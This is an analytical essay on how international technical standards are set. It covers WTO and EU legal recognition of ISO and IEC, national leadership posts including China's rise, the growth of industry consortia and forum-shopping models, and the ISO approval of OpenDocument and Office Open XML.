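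Suppose a country bases its regulation of electric heaters on an IEC standard. If the regulation serves a legitimate purpose, it is presumed under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and any country that objects has to show otherwise. A regulator that ignores the IEC standard doesn't get this protection and may have to defend its choice in a trade dispute. The standard is voluntary for companies until a government adopts it, but the protection gives governments a reason to do so.

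ISO seems to have benefited. An earlier version of the agreement dates from 1979, and the World Bank finds that the number of ISO committees rose sharply from that year. ISO membership among low- and middle-income countries jumped in 1993, as governments prepared for the WTO. Trade was growing anyway, and ISO had already begun to issue International Standards in 1971, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the treaties caused this growth. But Büthe and Mattli conclude that the WTO agreement sped up a move from national to international standards. Most new product standards were national in the mid-1980s, but by 2010 most were essentially international, even when national bodies published them under their own names.

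The agreement does not name ISO, IEC or any other body whose standards count as international. The WTO's parallel agreement on food safety and animal and plant health does name some, and one of them shows that official standing can turn a body with no reputation for writing standards into an active standard-setter. When talks on that agreement began in 1986, negotiators identified the International Plant Protection Convention as the relevant authority on plant health. At the time, the convention had no international secretariat and no mandate to write international standards. The United Nations' food agency created the secretariat in 1992 and adopted a revised convention in 1997. By the end of 2004 the convention had adopted 21 standards, according to the WTO's *World Trade Report 2005*.

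An official role doesn't guarantee that a body will cover its field. The same agreement gives the Codex Alimentarius Commission an official role in food safety. Countries have set residue limits for 1,144 pesticides in rice, but Codex has approved limits for only 66 of them.

### Who counts as international?

In 2000 the WTO committee responsible for technical barriers agreed on six principles for developing international standards. McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström (2018), in *How Does the Regular Work of WTO Influence Regional Trade Agreements*, call this arguably the committee's most important decision in more than twenty years. The principles are:

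- transparency: interested parties in all WTO countries can see what a body is working on and have time to comment;
- openness: relevant bodies from all WTO countries can join without discrimination;
- impartiality and consensus: the process does not favour a particular supplier, country or region;
- effectiveness and relevance: standards respond to real needs of regulators and markets;
- coherence: bodies avoid duplicating each other's work;
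- the development dimension: bodies help developing countries to take part.

Most of these principles describe good procedure, which a new body could adopt. But coherence favours bodies that already work on a subject. A second body that starts work on a subject ISO already covers can expect questions about duplication, however open its meetings are.

Americans and Europeans have disagreed about which bodies qualify. Büthe and Witte report that many Americans would include any organisation that doesn't restrict membership by nationality and whose standards are used in more than one country. That would cover ASTM and, by the same logic, IEEE. Europeans usually wanted equal representation for each country, as in ISO and IEC. They argued that a body cannot be both national and international without a conflict of interest. Americans could answer that the agreement names no bodies, as the US Commerce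 Department notes in *International Standards*. Weiss (2016) argues that the 2000 decision makes an organisation's process decisive, not its name, though ASTM published the article and has an interest in that reading.

Both sides can cite the wording of the openness principle. A body like IEEE can be open to engineers everywhere, but the principle refers to "relevant bodies" of WTO members, which suggests organisations rather than individuals. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in *US – Tuna II*, a dispute over dolphin-safe labels, that a group which countries could join only by invitation was not an international standardising body. The ruling confirmed that openness matters but did not settle whether open individual membership is enough.

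ISO and IEC gain from uncertainty about which bodies count as sources of international standards. Büthe and Witte found that everyone, including American companies, accepted these two, while other bodies' claims remained in dispute. A cautious regulator therefore has a reason to choose their documents. IEEE also benefits from its agreements with them, because an IEEE document that is also an ISO or IEC standard avoids the dispute.

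### Harmonised standards in Europe

European law connects standards to regulation more tightly. Before 1985 the European Community tried to write detailed technical requirements into its laws, product by product, which proved unworkable. Under the New Approach adopted that year, a law sets only the essential requirements for health and safety, and the European Commission asks CEN, CENELEC or the telecommunications body ETSI for standards that supply the detail. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that products following it meet the legal requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity").

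A toy manufacturer, for example, may ignore the harmonised standard, but it then has to show by other means that its toy satisfies the law. Following the standard is usually easier, so a voluntary standard can become nearly compulsory in practice. The EU's AI Act uses the same arrangement.

Only those three European organisations can write harmonised standards, but ISO and IEC often supply the text. In the early 2000s, 75 percent of CENELEC's standards were identical to IEC standards or drew on them. ISO and IEC also recognise a regional body only if it commits to using international standards wherever possible. The European organisations' official status can therefore strengthen ISO and IEC even when the law does not mention them.

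Legal recognition concentrates authority only when governments give it to a few bodies. It has done so much less in the United States, where the federal government has adopted private standards from many organisations. The number it had adopted rose from about 3,400 in 1991 to about 8,000 in 1996. American regulations refer, for instance, to the National Fire Protection Association for electrical wiring and to the mechanical engineers' society ASME for boilers.

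### Are ISO and IEC uncontested?

In The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy*, Büthe and Mattli argue that private bodies often face no competition in making global rules. One organisation is the obvious place to make rules "in its area of expertise", and any standard it issues becomes the global rule. They attribute this mainly to governments, which want common rules for world markets but often lack the expertise to write them.

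Büthe and Mattli's three main cases are ISO, IEC and the International Accounting Standards Board, whose financial reporting rules apply to companies in more than a hundred countries. These cases show that private bodies can reach such a position. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because Büthe and Mattli chose them for their importance. The claim that a published standard becomes the global rule is also too strong, as ISO's competing container sizes show. Elsewhere, Büthe and Mattli describe other routes to a standard, including competition between companies, as with Blu-ray discs.

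Sources often put ISO and IEC's share of international product standards at 85 percent, but they don't all apply the figure to the same set of standards. Büthe and Witte attribute it to ISO's and IEC's "own estimates", citing a page of ISO statistics from January 2003, and apply it only to consensus standards. In 2005 the WTO used the same percentage for all international standards. Büthe and Mattli gave about 80 percent of product standards in their 2010 chapter, but 85 percent in their book *The New Global Rulers*.

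Büthe and Mattli give totals for 2010 of more than 18,000 ISO standards and 6,000 IEC standards. "Product standards" is probably the wrong label for these totals, because they cover everything the two bodies had produced. Büthe and Mattli distinguish product standards from management standards such as ISO 9000, which describe how an organisation runs its processes.

The World Bank's more recent counts let us test how much the figure depends on which other bodies we include. The table starts with ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, and then adds others.

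| Bodies included | Total standards | Share from ISO and IEC |
|---|---|---|
| ISO, IEC and ITU | 35,400 | 81 percent |
| Also IETF | 43,100 | 66 percent |
| Also ASTM | 56,000 | 51 percent |
| Also Codex and the UN bodies for aviation and transport in Europe | 79,400 | 36 percent |

For 2000, the first row would give 87 percent, so the famous figure is plausible for its time if one counts mainly the traditional international bodies. It is not plausible if one also counts ASTM or the Internet's standards, and the table still leaves out IEEE and industry consortia. The last row understates the share, because Codex counts each pesticide residue limit as a separate standard.

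All these percentages count a rarely used terminology list the same as the standard for shipping containers. In 2024 individual high-income countries adopted between 1 and 1,500 ISO standards and between 0 and 39 ASTM standards, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2025*. Measured by adoption, ISO leads ASTM by far more than the size of their catalogues suggests. But companies can also use an ASTM standard directly without waiting for a national body to adopt it, so this comparison probably overstates ISO's lead.

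### One subject or every subject?

The three causes could make one body dominant in each subject without making the same body dominant in many. A bolt maker gains when other companies use the same threads, but not when the organisation that sets thread standards also writes the standards for cinema film. If each of 100 equal-sized subjects had a different body writing all its standards, the HHI would be 1 within each subject but 0.01 across all of them.

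Standard-setting is partly divided by field in this way. The WTO's 2005 report cites a list of 49 international standards bodies, and telecommunications, food and aviation have their own. The objection therefore seems right about network effects, which help to explain why one bolt thread becomes standard but not why ISO covers both bolts and film.

Reputation and official standing carry over from one subject to another more easily. ISO's 270 active technical committees and 509 subcommittees share a rulebook, a central office and a network of national members, so adding a committee costs much less than founding a new organisation. Companies that trust ISO's procedure in one field have some reason to trust it in another, and a government that accepts ISO as an international body doesn't need to repeat the decision for each subject. These advantages, together with the agreements that divided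 subjects among standards bodies, explain ISO's breadth better than network effects do.

That breadth can make power look more concentrated than it is. The experts who write standards for screw threads and for toys sit on different committees and may never meet. Both committees work under ISO's name and procedure, but the power to write standards is spread across hundreds of groups. A large catalogue also doesn't guarantee control of any particular subject, as ISO and IEC found with the Internet.

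## Who leads the work inside these bodies, and did wider membership change that?

Each ISO or IEC committee has a secretariat. Experts write the first drafts in the committee's working groups, each led by a convenor. ISO (2024) counted 766 committees and subcommittees and 2,506 working groups at the end of 2023, so ISO alone has more than 3,000 leadership posts. Any full member can vote on a draft standard, but a small group of countries holds most of these posts.

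### Why the posts matter more than a vote

Committees make most of the choices before countries vote. According to Büthe and Mattli, they settle a standard's scope and basic principles first and add detail as the draft advances. They don't normally reopen earlier decisions unless members reject the draft outright, and they can overrule an objection made without technical reasons. A country that first studies a draft when the ballot opens therefore has only weeks to work out how the standard would affect its industry and build a technical case against it.

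Suppose 30 countries are voting on a standard for a valve. Twelve prefer design A and eighteen prefer design B, but all would rather have either design than no standard. If the draft contains A and the final ballot offers only A or nothing, all 30 vote for A. B would also have passed unanimously if the draft had contained it. The eighteen could have argued for B while the committee was taking comments, but they would have had to notice the problem and persuade a committee led by someone else.

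Büthe and Mattli note that holding a secretariat gives a country a chance to set the agenda. DIN, the German national body, describes its many secretariats as bringing "the opportunity to have a great influence". Gabler (2021), speaking for DIN in the German parliament, said that leading committees lets a country occupy strategic fields. In *Standardisation meets global competition*, an article for the German workplace-safety body KAN, Gabler adds that positions taken early have a decisive effect in new digital fields, citing the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI as an example. DIN has an interest in making its posts sound valuable, but its claim fits both the procedure and what companies told Büthe and Mattli in a survey.

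### China's rise and the OECD's lead

The United States Studies Centre compiled a dataset of leadership posts from annual reports, archived web pages and other records. China held 21 secretariats and convenorships at ISO in 1998 and 373 in 2023, more than any country except the United States and Germany. Members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, still held 84 percent of the posts in 2023. The share held by non-OECD countries other than China rose from 1 percent to 4.5 percent and has stayed near that level for about a decade.

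The Centre says the OECD's share fell by 13 percent, which could mean 13 percentage points or 13 percent of the original share. The two readings differ little because the OECD started with nearly all the posts. Its 1998 share would be 97 percent on the first reading and 96.6 percent on the second. The first fits slightly better, since China had only 21 posts and the rest of the world had 1 percent. On either reading, most of the share the OECD lost went to China.

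ISO's own count for the end of 2023 gives almost the same shares:

| Country or group | Secretariats | Convenorships | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 93 | 416 | 15.6 percent |
| Germany | 133 | 367 | 15.3 percent |
| China | 81 | 292 | 11.4 percent |
| Japan | 81 | 228 | 9.4 percent |
| United Kingdom | 75 | 229 | 9.3 percent |
| France | 82 | 220 | 9.2 percent |
| Other OECD countries | 177 | 649 | 25.2 percent |
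| All other countries | 47 | 102 | 4.6 percent |

No country dominates ISO on its own, but the top six hold 70 percent of the posts, and 111 of the 169 members hold none. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) across countries is about 0.09, roughly what it would be if eleven countries held equal shares.

China found it easier to join committees than to lead them. It was a participating member of 465 ISO committees and subcommittees in 2005 and of 763 in 2024, more than any of the major Western countries. SESEC, a European project that follows standards work in China, reported that in November 2021 China ranked first in participation but sixth in secretariats. China belonged to all 22 subcommittees of JTC 1, the joint committee on information technology, and ran none of them.

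More recently, China's growth has come from leading working groups. Between 2019 and 2023, its ISO secretariats rose only from 79 to 81, while its working group convenorships rose from 199 to 292. Because working groups write the drafts, China's influence on the content of standards may have grown more than the number of secretariats suggests. A country can also create convenorships by proposing new work. At a JTC 1 meeting in Chengdu in November 2025, China proposed a group on neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware modelled on the brain, and a Chinese expert became its convenor, according to SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025*.

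Germany still leads in the latest figures. The KAN article puts DIN's share of ISO secretariats at 17.1 percent, compared with 17.4 percent in Gabler's 2021 presentation. DIN's *Deutschland bleibt weltweit führend beim Engagement in der internationalen Normung* warns that China has doubled its share and that Germany needs to catch up in digital fields.

IEC has changed less. OECD countries have held more than 90 percent of its secretariats since 2012. In 2024 Germany held 38 and the United States 27. China held 15, up from six in 2012. Over the same period, the share held by countries outside the OECD other than China fell from 2 percent to 1 percent.

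The same countries also sit on the governing boards. ISO and IEC each have one board for general management and another that oversees technical work. In 2024 Australia, China, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States sat on all four boards, according to the United States Studies Centre. Together they held half of the 64 seats it lists.

### Cheaper membership for poorer countries

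ISO has tried for more than sixty years to involve poorer countries, so it is a useful test of whether making it cheaper to join spreads influence. As former colonies became independent, they needed standards in order to trade, but they were less interested in the nuts and bolts that ISO had worked on until then. In 1961 ISO set up a committee for them, where members could discuss their needs and share experience.

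Delimatsis and colleagues describe the measures that followed. ISO introduced correspondent membership in 1964 and subscriber membership in 1992, so that countries could follow its work without paying the full cost of membership. The 1985 training programme also sponsored some members to attend technical meetings. In 2003 ISO added "twinning" to its rules, which lets a richer and a poorer country work together, for example by jointly leading a committee or working group. It extended the idea in 2007 under the name "partnering".

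ISO's membership has grown a lot since delegates from 25 countries planned the organization in London in 1946. By January 2010 it had 105 full members and 57 in cheaper categories, and at the end of 2023 it had 127 full members and 42 others. But in the last decade of that growth, the share of leadership posts held by countries other than China and the OECD members hardly changed.

Even the 4.5 percent was concentrated in a few countries. India, Iran, South Africa, Brazil, Malaysia and Russia held 110 of the group's 149 posts in 2023. Sub-Saharan African countries other than South Africa held eight.

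Many poorer countries have also joined committees but can do little in them. In 2024, according to the World Bank, low-income countries took part in an average of 20 ISO and IEC committees, and high-income countries in 228. The gap in delegates was much wider, with low-income countries sending an average of nine to ISO committee meetings and high-income countries 525. A country with nine delegates for 20 committees can't attend most of them, let alone lead one.

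ISO's measures mainly made it cheaper to join and attend. The cheaper memberships come with fewer rights to participate, so a country that saves money this way gives up some influence. Online meetings have removed much of the travel cost, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The World Bank dedicates flagship publication to standards* (2026), and 89 percent of ISO's technical meetings in 2023 were online or partly online. But someone still has to pay experts to prepare for the meetings, and a secretariat needs staff year after year. In the United States, ANSI hands most of its secretariats to organisations from the industry concerned, according to its *US Secretariats*. Many poorer countries probably have few organisations that could do this work.

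ISO's own spending on the problem is modest. Its *Shaping the future through standards* puts spending on capacity building at 2.7 million Swiss francs in 2024, about 5 percent of total expenditure.

Poorer countries have held a far larger share of seats on ISO's governing Council, where members choose who sits, than of secretariats and convenorships. In 1980 the Council recommended that members keep in mind that six seats should go to developing countries. In 2024 countries other than China and the OECD members held eight of the 20 seats. ISO can reserve seats on a board fairly easily, but it can't create the engineers and budgets needed to lead technical work.

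This doesn't prove that the measures failed, because poorer countries might have had even fewer posts without them, and some of the programmes aimed to help countries use standards rather than write them. ISO is still working on the problem. According to JSA's *2025年 ISO年次会合報告*, a Japanese report on the meeting, ISO's developing-country members met in October 2025 to discuss a plan for 2026 to 2030, and leadership skills were among the topics.

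Some newcomers did gain leadership roles. South Korea had no ISO secretariats in 2000 and 20 in 2021. Its rise doesn't show in the figures for non-OECD countries because it joined the OECD in 1996. To encourage participation, China's government gave companies tax credits or subsidies based on the number of experts they sent or the proposals they submitted. Both countries had large export industries and could pay for sustained work. Their success suggests that the main obstacle was the cost of participating fully, which cheaper membership does little to reduce.

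### Early information and a single voice

Rich countries can all afford to send experts, but Büthe and Mattli noticed in interviews that their companies don't benefit equally from international standards. American and European companies both expected more standards to come from international bodies, but the Europeans were much happier about it.

Two familiar theories don't explain this gap. If international standards simply reflected national power, American companies should have done about as well as European ones, since the United States and Europe had similar economic weight. If engineers looked only for the best technical solution, neither side should have had a systematic advantage.

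Büthe and Mattli explain a country's influence in these bodies by institutional complementarity, meaning how well its domestic institutions fit the international one. Countries have more influence in ISO and IEC when they learn about a project early and present one agreed position. In most European countries, companies work through a single national body organised much like ISO. That body has good reason to tell them about international projects, and its committees already exist to turn different views into one national position.

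The hundreds of competing American standards organisations, by contrast, offer news about international projects as a benefit of paid membership. A company can belong to several of them and still hear about a project late. American delegates may also arrive with conflicting views, which makes it easier for other countries to dismiss their objections.

To test this, Büthe and Mattli surveyed companies in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom in 2001 and 2002. They chose five industries: chemicals, rubber and plastics, medical devices, petroleum products, and iron and steel. They received 1,385 responses, a rate of 32 percent, which they say is about twice that of a typical business survey.

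| Survey result | US companies | European companies |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that standards should be developed first and foremost internationally | 52 percent | 93 percent |
| Say that (early) involvement is important for influencing a standard | 73 percent | 79 percent |
| Know about a relevant new standard by the public enquiry stage | under 70 percent | 83 percent |
| Often ask their national standards body for help | 3 percent | 16 percent |

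The public enquiry is the last stage at which companies can affect a standard's technical content, and nearly a third of American companies typically heard about new standards too late to do so. American companies also reported more often that the first proposals for new standards differed from their existing practices.

Regional differences in company size or exports might have explained the gap, so Büthe and Mattli controlled for both, along with switching costs and previous committee experience. European companies were still 11.5 percentage points less likely than American companies to be involved rarely or never, and 6.9 points more likely to be involved often. Companies seldom asked governments to intervene, and the Americans asked their Commerce Department less often than Europeans asked their own authorities. This counts against the idea that state power decides most disputes in ISO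 and IEC.

The survey is good evidence of differences between American and European companies in those industries at that time, but it covered only rich countries and relied on what companies said about their own influence. The theory can't explain China's rise by itself. Having an agreed national position probably helps, and China's national body is part of the government, but such a position is of little use to a country that can't send experts to defend it. Fragmentation also hasn't kept the United States out of leadership, since it held nine more ISO posts than Germany in 2023. That lead is small, though, given that the American economy is several times larger.

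### Do posts follow innovation?

China's rise in leadership looks less like a takeover when compared with its economic growth. The United States Studies Centre compared countries' leadership posts with two rough measures of innovation, patents in force and science and engineering articles. Countries with more of either generally held more posts. China had fewer posts than its patents and articles would predict, while Germany and several other European countries had more.

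This comparison doesn't show whether innovation causes leadership, because rich countries can pay for both. Chinese subsidies may also inflate the number of patents. India is an obvious exception. In 2022 it ranked third in the world for science and engineering articles, but in 2024 it ranked 15th for ISO leadership posts, with 24, and had no IEC secretariats, even though its government had set a goal of more leadership in 2018. China's leadership posts also lagged behind its research until about 2009, so India's may yet catch up.

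Governments and companies can still use these posts to pursue their interests, even if the posts broadly follow economic weight. *The Politics of International Standardization* (Bjørkholt, 2025) presents StanDat, a database on how ISO develops standards. Bjørkholt finds through quantitative analysis that political, economic and strategic factors drive the process. This challenges an older view, which Büthe and Mattli also reject, that ISO's experts mainly work together to solve technical problems.

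More posts don't always bring a matching increase in influence. A study of China's role in standards, ordered by the US Congress and based partly on a survey of American industry, found that China's effective influence in ISO and IEC had grown very little by 2022, despite its greater activity. Companies complained more about the standards arm of the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. Private companies can join it directly, and a standard can pass without a formal vote if nobody comments on it within a month. Chinese companies' share of yearly contributions to its standards rose from 4 percent in 2002 to 55 percent in 2021. Committee rules may therefore have limited what China could do with its new posts in ISO and IEC.

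All these figures are by country, but most of the experts work for companies. An American company with specialists in Los Angeles, London, Frankfurt, Singapore and Sydney could pay for members of five national delegations. The specialists might disagree and would formally represent different countries, but the company would hear about the work early from all of them. An expert's nationality can be misleading too, since Chinese companies such as Huawei have hired experienced Western specialists to represent them.

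Influence is more concentrated than the national figures suggest if a few multinationals pay for many of the experts, and less concentrated if the American posts belong to hundreds of unrelated companies and associations. The available data don't show which is true, because ISO and IEC publish leadership posts by country and not by employer. They also don't publish records of how countries voted over time or which country proposed what.

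## Did the spread of industry consortia weaken the older bodies?

From the 1980s, a computer company that wanted a standard could sign an agreement with a few other companies and start writing it, without persuading a national delegation or waiting for a ballot. So many groups formed in 1988 that commentators called it "The Year of the Consortium", according to Lucash Gesmer & Updegrove's *Evolving the Role of Government in Private Industry Standard Setting* (2001). Most were marketing partnerships between large computer companies competing for markets such as Unix machines, and few set out to write formal standards.

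But there was a real technical need for faster standards, because a computer contains parts and software from many manufacturers that all have to work together. ISO and IEC could take years to agree on a standard, and by then the product might be out of date. A consortium also let its founders choose their partners, settle patent terms in advance and sometimes keep a competitor out of the leadership.

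Biddle's *Linux Foundation is Eating the World* describes how the legal work of setting up a consortium became easier. Early groups often consisted only of contracts. Under the arrangement USB popularized, "promoter" companies ran the group, "contributors" supplied ideas without a final say, and "adopters" built products. Groups that consisted only of contracts had no legal identity, so they couldn't open a bank account or own a trademark, and one company could be liable for what another did. Many later groups incorporated as non-profits under American state law. Founders still had to negotiate each group's rules from scratch, so in 2015 the Joint Development Foundation began to offer a "consortium in a box" with a menu of ready-made legal terms.

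Having a say in a consortium's decisions can still be expensive. In the LoRa Alliance, a wireless consortium, only members who pay $50,000 can nominate and vote for directors.

### Who joins, and how fast they work

Unlike ISO, the Internet standards group IETF consists of individuals, and anyone can join a working group's mailing list. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for web pages, and Ecma International, an information technology industry association, have organisations as members. OASIS, which writes standards for exchanging data and documents, admits both organisations and individuals. A company can argue its case in any of these groups without first winning over the other companies in its country.

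Writers differ on which organizations count as consortia. Biddle counts Ecma and OASIS as formal standards bodies and IETF as a consortium, but all three work outside the system of national bodies.

Speed is harder to compare. ISO normally gives a project 36 months to reach the approval stage, while Ecma took about a year to standardize Office Open XML, a format for office documents that Microsoft had already written. *Attributes and Dynamic Development Phases of Informal ICT Standards Consortia* (Pohlmann, 2010) argues that consortia respond faster to markets, but its data cover when groups appeared and disappeared, not how long their standards took.

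The historian JoAnne Yates thinks the newer groups are "trading speed for balance". In an interview for Eastwood's *Engineering standards have long supported the world economy. But future challenges abound*, she says that corporate consortia often put producers' needs ahead of users'. Pohlmann's membership figures fit that description. Vendors and other commercial organisations make up 94 percent of members, consumer groups 4 percent, universities 3 percent and government bodies 0.2 percent. About 69 percent of the consortia have tiers of membership, and members who pay more usually get more votes or a veto.

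### Counting the consortia

Most counts of consortia rely on a survey that CEN, a European standards body, began publishing in the late 1990s. It listed information technology consortia that had an active international membership and did not exist just to promote one vendor. *Trends in ICT Standards in European Standardisation Bodies and Standards Consortia* (Blind and Gauch, 2005) reports that the survey listed 269 groups in June 2000 and 169 in October 2004. Of the original 269, 103 (38 percent) were still on the list in 2004.

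Pohlmann followed the survey through 15 editions. The number of consortia recovered to a peak of 304 in 2006, and then 50 closed or merged within about a year. He connects the two declines to the dot-com crash and the American mortgage crisis, although the evidence is mainly the timing.

| Count | Date | Groups | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind and Gauch | June 2000 | 269 | Consortia in CEN's survey |
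| Blind and Gauch | October 2004 | 169 | The same survey |
| Pohlmann | 2006 | 304 | The same survey, at its peak |
| Pohlmann | 1998–2009 | 435 | Every consortium that appeared in the survey |
| Pohlmann | 1998–2009 | 711 | The same, plus 276 from a second list |

The second list came from Andrew Updegrove, a lawyer whose firm has formed or represented more than 230 consortia and foundations. His *Standards Setting Organizations List* now has 1,120 entries. That figure includes formal standards bodies and open-source projects, so comparing it with the 304 would exaggerate the growth.

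The high turnover suggests that starting a group was much easier than keeping it going. Pohlmann found that 78 percent of the groups had fewer than 100 members and 84 percent had a narrow purpose, often a single standard. Several hundred such groups can spread the power to write standards across an industry while a few companies control each group.

### Choosing who approves a standard

With so many groups to choose from, a company could look for one likely to approve its technology. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyzes how a company should choose, based on how approval affects users, who can't fully judge a technology themselves.

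Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, give a simple version. The value of a proposed standard to its users is

U = a + b + c

Here a is the proposal's strength that everyone can see, which is lower if the proposal has good rivals. Its hidden quality is b, which neither the users nor the sponsor (the company behind the proposal) knows. Concessions to users, such as free patent licences, are c. Users adopt the standard if they expect U to be at least zero.

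The sponsor first chooses a standards body and a level of concessions. The body then studies the proposal, learns b, and endorses it if

U + α × (the sponsor's profit) ≥ 0

The number α measures how friendly the body is to sponsors. A body with an α of zero considers only the users, while one with a high α will endorse some proposals that are bad for users. In the last step, the users decide whether to adopt the proposal. They know the body's α, so they discount an endorsement from a lenient body.

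Suppose b is equally likely to be anywhere from −6 to 6, and a proposal has a visible strength of −1. Users will adopt it only if they expect b to average at least 1. The body can meet that requirement by endorsing any proposal with b above −4, since the average between −4 and 6 is 1. The proposal then has an 83 percent chance of endorsement. If the visible strength is −4, users need an average of 4, so the body must reject any proposal with b below 2, and the chance of endorsement falls to 33 percent.

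Each sponsor wants the friendliest body whose approval will still persuade users, but the sponsor with the weaker proposal needs a stricter body. Suppose a free licence is worth 1 point to users and reduces the sponsor's profit from 100 to 75.

| Visible strength | Free licence | Lowest cut-off that persuades users | Chance of endorsement | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | No | −4 | 83 percent | 83 |
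| −1 | Yes | −6 | 100 percent | 75 |
| −4 | No | 2 | 33 percent | 33 |
| −4 | Yes | 0 | 50 percent | 38 |

The stronger sponsor does better by keeping its royalties, while the weaker one does better by giving them up and still has to face a stricter standards body than the stronger sponsor.

This argument depends on the assumption that anyone can found a standards body, so sponsors can find one as friendly or as strict as they want. Lerner and Tirole find that when there are only a few bodies, a sponsor may have to concede more to users than it would like. Consortia that are easy to found therefore help sponsors, especially those whose technology is already attractive. But they don't make strict bodies useless, because sponsors with more doubtful proposals still need an endorsement that users will believe.

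### Testing the model

Chiao and colleagues collected the rules of nearly 60 standards bodies in computing, telecommunications and electronics, mostly as they stood in October 2002. They gave each body a friendliness score from 0 to 4, with one point for each of these features:

- it was a special interest group and not a traditional standards body;
- all its members were companies;
- it approved standards by simple majority;
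- it was founded after 1995.

A second score, from 0 to 2, measured the concessions each body required, based on its patent rules and on whether members had to accept binding settlement of disputes. The correlation between the two scores was −0.53, so friendlier bodies tended to require fewer concessions, as the model predicts. Bodies that required royalty-free licences had an average friendliness score of 0.6, compared with 1.6 for the others. The relationship was stronger in technical fields with many bodies, which also fits the model.

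Chiao and colleagues had no direct measure of how attractive each proposal was, so they used the maturity of the technical field, arguing that older fields have fewer unsolved problems. They found friendlier bodies in more mature fields. This is weaker evidence, because maturity could affect a body's rules in other ways.

The sample has problems too. It contains no bodies that had closed, and only 9 percent of those included required royalty-free licences, so that comparison depends on a handful of cases. The study also did not follow individual proposals to see where their sponsors took them. It supports the prediction about rules much better than the prediction about sponsors' choices.

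### How outside texts became ISO standards

ISO and IEC responded to the new groups partly by approving their work. Their joint committee, JTC 1, had two main routes for this.

The fast track let an organisation with a recognised link to JTC 1 submit a finished text as a draft international standard, skipping the stages in which an ISO working group writes a draft and a committee revises it. National bodies had one month to review the text and five months to vote, and the usual two conditions for approval applied. If the vote failed, the national bodies could meet to discuss changes and then reconsider their votes. If it still failed, the sponsor could start again under the ordinary procedure.

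The other route was for publicly available specifications, documents that an outside group had already published. Once JTC 1 had accepted the group as a submitter, the group could put its specifications to a vote.

Both routes let national bodies make the final decision on a text they hadn't written. They could ask for changes, but the sponsor often had products that already used the design. ISO and IEC gained standards in fields where they might otherwise have had none, and the outside groups could call their specifications international standards.

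### Two formats for office documents

OpenDocument and Office Open XML are rival formats for text documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Both became ISO/IEC standards, but people outside ISO and IEC wrote them.

OpenDocument came from OpenOffice.org, an open-source office software project. OASIS developed the format further and approved it in May 2005. A year earlier, a European Commission committee had encouraged OASIS to submit the finished standard to ISO, according to Cover Pages (2006). Linux Today's *OpenDocument Approved by ISO/IEC Members* reported that the ISO/IEC ballot closed on 1 May 2006 with a few abstentions and no votes against. ISO gave the standard the number ISO/IEC 26300 (ISO, 2006).

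OpenDocument became an ISO/IEC standard through the route for publicly available specifications. The responsible subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 34, then considered a resolution asking for the ISO/IEC edition to be free online, because the OASIS edition already was. ISO normally sells its standards, so OASIS's free edition was putting pressure on that practice.

Microsoft wrote Office Open XML and took it to Ecma, where other companies joined the work. Ecma published it as its own standard and submitted it to JTC 1's fast track in December 2006. According to Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007), in the vote that closed in September 2007, 53 percent of the participating members' votes were in favour and 26 percent of all votes were against. The draft therefore met neither condition for approval.

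National bodies had sent 3,500 comments. Removing duplicates left just over 1,000 issues for a five-day meeting in Geneva in February 2008 (ISO, 2008). Delegates discussed the issues they considered most important, such as accessibility and date formats, and voted on the rest. Enough countries then changed their positions for the draft to pass in March.

China, India, Brazil, Canada, South Africa and Iran still voted against Open XML, according to *News flash* (2008) from the OpenDoc Society, which supported the rival format. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, but Thomasnet's *ISO and IEC Members approve publishing of Open XML standard* reported that the appeals did not win enough support on the ISO and IEC technical boards. The European Commission also asked several national bodies about alleged irregularities in the process, according to *OOXML adopted as a new standard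 by ISO* (2008) from the digital rights group EDRi.

| | OpenDocument | Office Open XML |
|---|---|---|
| First authors | OpenOffice.org project | Microsoft |
| Outside body | OASIS | Ecma |
| Route into JTC 1 | Publicly available specification | Fast track |
| First ISO/IEC vote | Passed in 2006 | Failed in 2007 |
| Final vote | The same vote | Passed in 2008 |
| Best-known software using it by default | LibreOffice, a successor to OpenOffice.org | Microsoft Office |

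Microsoft Office 2007 was already saving files in Microsoft's new format before the first ISO/IEC vote, so the format didn't need ISO to reach many users. Microsoft may have wanted ISO's approval anyway because a rival format, OpenDocument, had been an international standard since May 2006. In Lerner and Tirole's model, a proposal looks weaker when it has a good rival, so Ecma's endorsement may not have been enough for governments that considered international standardization when buying software.

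The failed vote carried a risk for Microsoft because it was public. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2008) presents a later model, in which sellers first try a demanding certifier that doesn't reveal its rejections, then turn to a less demanding one if it rejects them. ISO announces the results of disputed votes, so its approval is harder to seek quietly.

The friendliness of JTC 1, which the basic model would treat as fixed, depended on which countries took part and who sat on their national committees, where companies with an interest in the result could be members. Leenaars (2007), in *ooXML*, counted 14 votes against the draft among what he called the original 30 members of JTC 1. By the end of the ballot, JTC 1 had 41 participating members, so about eleven countries had apparently joined. These newcomers could have changed the outcome of a closer vote, but they didn't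 decide the 2007 result. The draft could have won at most 16 of the original members' 30 votes, well short of the required two-thirds.

### Which powers moved?

Of the four powers over a standard, the power to write it spread the most. *How Many Standards in a Laptop?*, by Biddle and colleagues, identified 251 standards in a laptop from around 2010. Consortia had developed 44 percent of them, formal bodies 36 percent and single companies 20 percent. ISO and IEC can't have written more than about a third of these standards, and probably wrote far fewer, because the formal category includes other bodies such as IEEE.

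The organization that wrote a standard often continued to maintain it after sending it to JTC 1. OASIS went on to produce new versions of OpenDocument, and IEEE kept control of its Ethernet and Wi-Fi standards. Responsibility for Office Open XML, however, passed to a JTC 1 subcommittee, though Ecma continued to take part.

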